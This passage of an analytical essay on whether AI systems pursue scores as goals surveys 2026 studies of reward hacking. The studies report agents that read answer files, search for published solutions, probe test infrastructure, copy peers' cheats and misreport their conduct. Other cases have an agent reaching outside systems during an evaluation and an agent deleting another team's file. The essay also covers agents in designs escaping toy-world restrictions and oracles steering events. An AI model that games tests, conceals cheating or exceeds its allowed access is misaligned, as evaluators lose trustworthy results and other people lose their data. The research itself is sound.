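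Cheating can come from a final goal, an instrumental goal or a trained habit. An AI with a final goal about the score should look for new ways to raise it, even if it does the task worse as a result. If the score is only a means to something else, the AI should stop pursuing it when it is no longer useful. A habit can continue even when it serves no purpose. As with the painting machines described earlier, the general way to distinguish these causes is to change the situation in many ways and see what the behaviour follows.

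In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) used a version of this method. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's files. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

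The drop in cheating doesn't show which goal the models had. The stricter instructions forbade cheating and also made it count as failing, so either obedience or a goal of passing would explain the drop. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which looks more like the flexible pursuit of a goal than a fixed habit. However, four models cheated more after being told not to, which neither obedience nor a goal of passing explains well. Looking up an answer online might also be a harmless habit from ordinary work, where users usually welcome it.

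A larger set of experiments points towards imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested 20,111 agents running six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too.

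An agent that wants acceptance would have much less reason to copy a cheat that had failed than one that had worked. Yet most agents copied cheats labeled "rejected", which looks more like a tendency to do what others do. The agents weren't ignoring the score altogether, though, because even more of them, nearly all, copied cheats labeled "accepted".

The effect also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record. The first group might have acquired a habit or learned that this kind of reviewer accepts cheats. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A strong and stable desire for the score should have produced more cheating among agents without such neighbours,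 unless they didn't know how to cheat or didn't expect it to work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often, their written reasoning didn't discuss the cheat. This could mean that the cheating was habitual, but the evidence is weak, since a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence its behaviour. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

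### Taking resources and leaving the task

Minsky worried about an AI taking computers to help it find a proof. One of AISI's evaluations came closer to this than most. A setup error had made a task impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the evaluation's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The model used a computer outside its task only as a means of getting the answer, so this is evidence of an instrumental goal. Its persistence also fits the earlier argument that hard goals create the strongest reasons to look for resources elsewhere.

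*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simpler case from the security company Gray Swan, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent had no use for the space itself, so nothing suggests that it wanted storage as a resource. It may have been pursuing the literal task or following a habit of deleting large files, and the other team would have lost its file in both cases.

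METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation launched a wide range of "cheating R&D" (METR, 2026). This fits a final goal about the score, but agents that saw passing the evaluation as their task could have behaved the same way.

These cases show that AIs sometimes go outside a task to complete it or to pass a test. None shows an AI collecting computing power for its own sake, but the achievement reading doesn't predict that, because on that reading an AI would want hardware only as a means to a proof.

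### Models that stay within the task

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Cheating rates for 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

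The low end of this range is evidence that training on a score doesn't inevitably produce an AI that will do anything to raise it. GPT-6.2 Astra had opportunities to cheat and took them in fewer than one run in a hundred. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of the training data, so the model is unlikely to have learned the right answers in advance.

Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that how a model is trained, including its alignment training, has a substantial effect. If so, developers have some control over how an AI treats its score. AISI still expects cheating to be hard to eliminate, because people had been reporting it in leading models for more than a year.

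A low cheating rate isn't evidence of an abstract goal. A model might stay within its task because it wants to be honest, to follow instructions or to please the user. All three motives are about people or the physical world. A model that wanted a high score could also avoid cheating if it expected the evaluators to catch it.

Testing for the program reading would require a different experiment. Researchers could give an AI a hard problem in a toy city, then let it overwrite the stored traffic score or use extra hardware that the instructions neither allowed nor forbade, with no drawback or risk to doing either or both. An AI with the score reading would overwrite the score. One with the achievement reading would leave the score alone but use the hardware, and one with the program reading would have no reason to do either. Cheating tests mostly measure something like the first choice, so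 an AI that never cheated could still use the hardware every time.

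## Physical effects of an AI that does not care about them

Even if developers managed to give an AI a goal only about mathematics or a simulated world, so that it had no reason to influence the physical one, people would still act on its road plans, proofs and designs. Otherwise there would be little point in running it. Its output could therefore change the physical world a great deal, and not always for the better.

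### Designs that contain agents

Mennen thinks that copying designs from a toy world into ours could go catastrophically wrong if a design contains an agent that works out what sort of world it is in, instead of having a fixed belief that it is in the toy world. In the simulation, the agent would discover the toy world's physics and do something sensible, so the design would seem to work. Once people built it in the real world, the agent would notice that it was in a much bigger world, with people it could manipulate and computers it could hack.

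Suppose the AI in the toy city designs a controller for the traffic lights. One version changes the lights according to the length of the queues. Another contains a planner that looks for whatever would most reduce delays in the world around it. The toy city has only roads, vehicles and signals, so the best either version can do is time the lights well, and both score 100. In a real city, the planner could also send out false flood warnings to keep drivers at home.

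More tests in the same toy city wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two controllers do the same thing there. The AI that designed them has no reason to prefer the safe one, since nothing that happens in a real city affects its goal. It might even favour the planner if the toy city had accidents and roadworks that the AI couldn't foresee, because a controller that adapted to them might score 103. Correcting the simulation after each failure might not help either, because a controller that was quietly manipulating people could look like a success.

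Mennen suggests three remedies. Designers could build the AI so that it never proposes designs that contain agents, or find a reliable way to detect and reject such designs. Or they could let the AI create agents, provided those agents care only about the toy world and build only agents with the same restriction.

Avoiding or detecting agents requires a test for what counts as one. Hubinger faces this problem in a different proposal, in which developers train a model only to make predictions and stop if it starts searching for ways to achieve something. He considers it an open question whether prediction can be separated from this kind of search. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this driver?" probably has to search for that action, and a good model of traffic would have to answer many such questions. Even with a clear definition, developers would need to spot the search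 before the model learned to hide it.

Neither of these remedies works if the task is to design better AIs, because the design is then supposed to be an agent. Mennen's route to a controlled intelligence explosion therefore depends on successors inheriting the restriction. If the first AI has the restriction and passes it on, the second will do the same, and so on indefinitely. But an unrestricted successor has no reason to restrict the AIs it builds, so one mistake is enough to break the chain. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of passing the restriction on correctly, the restriction has about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. People could improve these odds by inspecting each successor, if they knew what to look for.

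The restriction would also make some agents less useful. A controller that cared only about the toy city would have to treat readings from real sensors as information about the toy city. If a burst water main flooded a junction and the toy city had no water mains, the controller might respond badly. An agent is worth including in a design because it can make sense of unexpected events, but that ability also helps it work out which world it is in.

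A commenter complained that Mennen gave no recipe for building such an AI and no proof that one exists. The commenter also asked why designers who can just "design it in such a way" that it creates only restricted agents wouldn't design it to be friendly to begin with. Mennen agreed that a recipe would be valuable and conceded that the task might be about as hard as aligning a general-purpose AI, though Mennen's intuition was that it would be easier. This is a large concession, because much of the scheme's appeal is that it seems to avoid the harder problem of general alignment.

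Hubinger's STEM AI has a similar weakness, because a model confined to science could still build another model that isn't. Hubinger notes that every approach to inner alignment has trouble extending a safety guarantee from one model to the models it produces, but he considers the problem particularly serious for STEM AI. For example, a model that knew only mathematics might be asked for the best possible proof-searching program. It could produce a general planner that behaved well in the sandbox but started looking for more hardware once it ran on a computer with an internet connection.

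### Whether toy-world solutions work in ours

In Shah's view, the unstated constraints that a toy world would lack also help designers find solutions. Shah argued that most constraints are very useful because they make the search for a solution much smaller, although people praise "thinking outside the box" when a designer drops one that turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible designs. If ten unstated constraints each settle one choice, a human designer has only 1,024 designs to consider. An AI without those constraints has to search the full million. If the toy world's score doesn't depend on the ten choices, the AI also has no reason to make them as people would want. The chance that it gets all ten right by luck is 1 in 1,024.

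Mennen's reply, that people already know enough physics for many engineering tasks, is most convincing for tasks that people can specify almost completely, such as designing an electronic filter. For other tasks, designers can add a missing constraint once they notice that a design has violated it. The violation does little harm if a bracket snaps on a test bench, but it can do a lot if people discover only after ten years that a new material is toxic.

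Shah's objection largely does not apply to pure mathematics. A formal statement contains every constraint that a proof has to meet, so if people have stated the theorem they meant, a proof found in a sealed simulation is also valid outside it. An AI with an abstract goal could therefore be very useful to mathematicians and to anyone whose plans depend on mathematics.

### How an answer can change events

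*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle, an AI that answers questions, and finds considerable challenges even with this narrow approach. One is that an answer can change what it describes.

*Predicting perverse donors* gives a deliberately artificial example. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks the charity to predict the donation, and will then give £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, so the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference, and the results would be the same if the donor added or subtracted a penny instead of £1.

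Real donors don't behave like this, and according to the essay, most predictions probably change events only slightly, but those that suggest a new course of action would have much larger effects. Suppose the owner of a company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks a trusted AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If the answer is ten million dollars, the owner may cancel every project except the one wild gamble that could earn that much. An AI could cause either outcome without malice, just by looking for a prediction that will still be accurate after the owner hears it.

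Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem mathematically. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate p of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

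An estimate p is honest if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper scores the AI with the quadratic rule, a standard formula. The score is twice the probability the AI gave to what happened, minus the sum p² + (1 − p)². If predictions did not influence events, the AI would get the highest expected score by reporting what it believed. The expected scores in this example are as follows.

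| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI scores best by predicting that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. If it had predicted 10%, the bank would probably have survived. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%. When there are only two possible outcomes and the prediction's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring prediction as close to an honest one as they like, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even requiring honesty wouldn't be enough to protect the bank, because a prediction of 90% would also be honest.

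The newspaper's AI has a goal about its score, so it isn't decoupled. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that judging oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable, which could be very dangerous even if their predictions don't come true. One proposed remedy is a *counterfactual oracle*. People sometimes erase its answer before anyone reads it, and score the oracle only then. The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and gains nothing by influencing readers.

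If the chance of a bank run without any announcement were 20%, a counterfactual oracle would answer 20%. If the newspaper then published that figure as its forecast, the formula would put the actual chance at about 16%, so the oracle would have made the bank safer without trying to. In another case, an equally indifferent answer could start a panic. Removing the incentive stops the AI from choosing its answer for its effects, but people who read the answer will still respond to it.

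### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Unlike a forecast of a bank run, a theorem can't become true because people believe it, but it can still change what they do, as AI-assisted discoveries in cryptography showed in 2026. Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. A faster method for solving one of those problems is pure mathematics, but it may also let someone read other people's messages.

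The first findings had little practical effect. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic then published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the company said these results had no practical consequences for existing security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

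Other findings, which remain secret, changed official plans. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed", and that they saw no immediate threat to the public.

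Governments and companies had begun to respond before that announcement:

- On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In June, a presidential order had given agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.
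- On December 3, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition aggressively, and called for a re-evaluation of existing projections in light of AI's rapid progress.
- Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

None of the official statements named a broken algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened the methods it tells operators to remove.

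Officials didn't need to know the models' goals to respond, and the companies' statement doesn't describe them. If an AI with the program reading had output the same mathematics within its fixed budget, the NSA would have had the same reason to act. Learning something new about existing mathematics was enough to change plans for a large part of the world's computer systems within days. Such a finding can even affect the secrecy of old messages because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

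The case is weaker evidence about *unforeseen* effects, because the companies were testing their models' cryptographic abilities on purpose. They knew that a discovery could be dangerous and were ready to handle it. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and consulted the government on what to disclose. The known effects so far are mostly these precautions. A harder case would be an AI that answered a question that looked purely academic, where people published the answer before discovering that it undermined a cipher.

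A decoupled goal would help the people making these decisions. An AI that cared only about the output of a fixed program would have no reason to resist if they kept its results secret, or to hide a message to someone else in a proof. But it would have no reason to keep the results from a criminal either. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Someone could run the same AI, ask it the same mathematical question and use the answer to read other people's messages.
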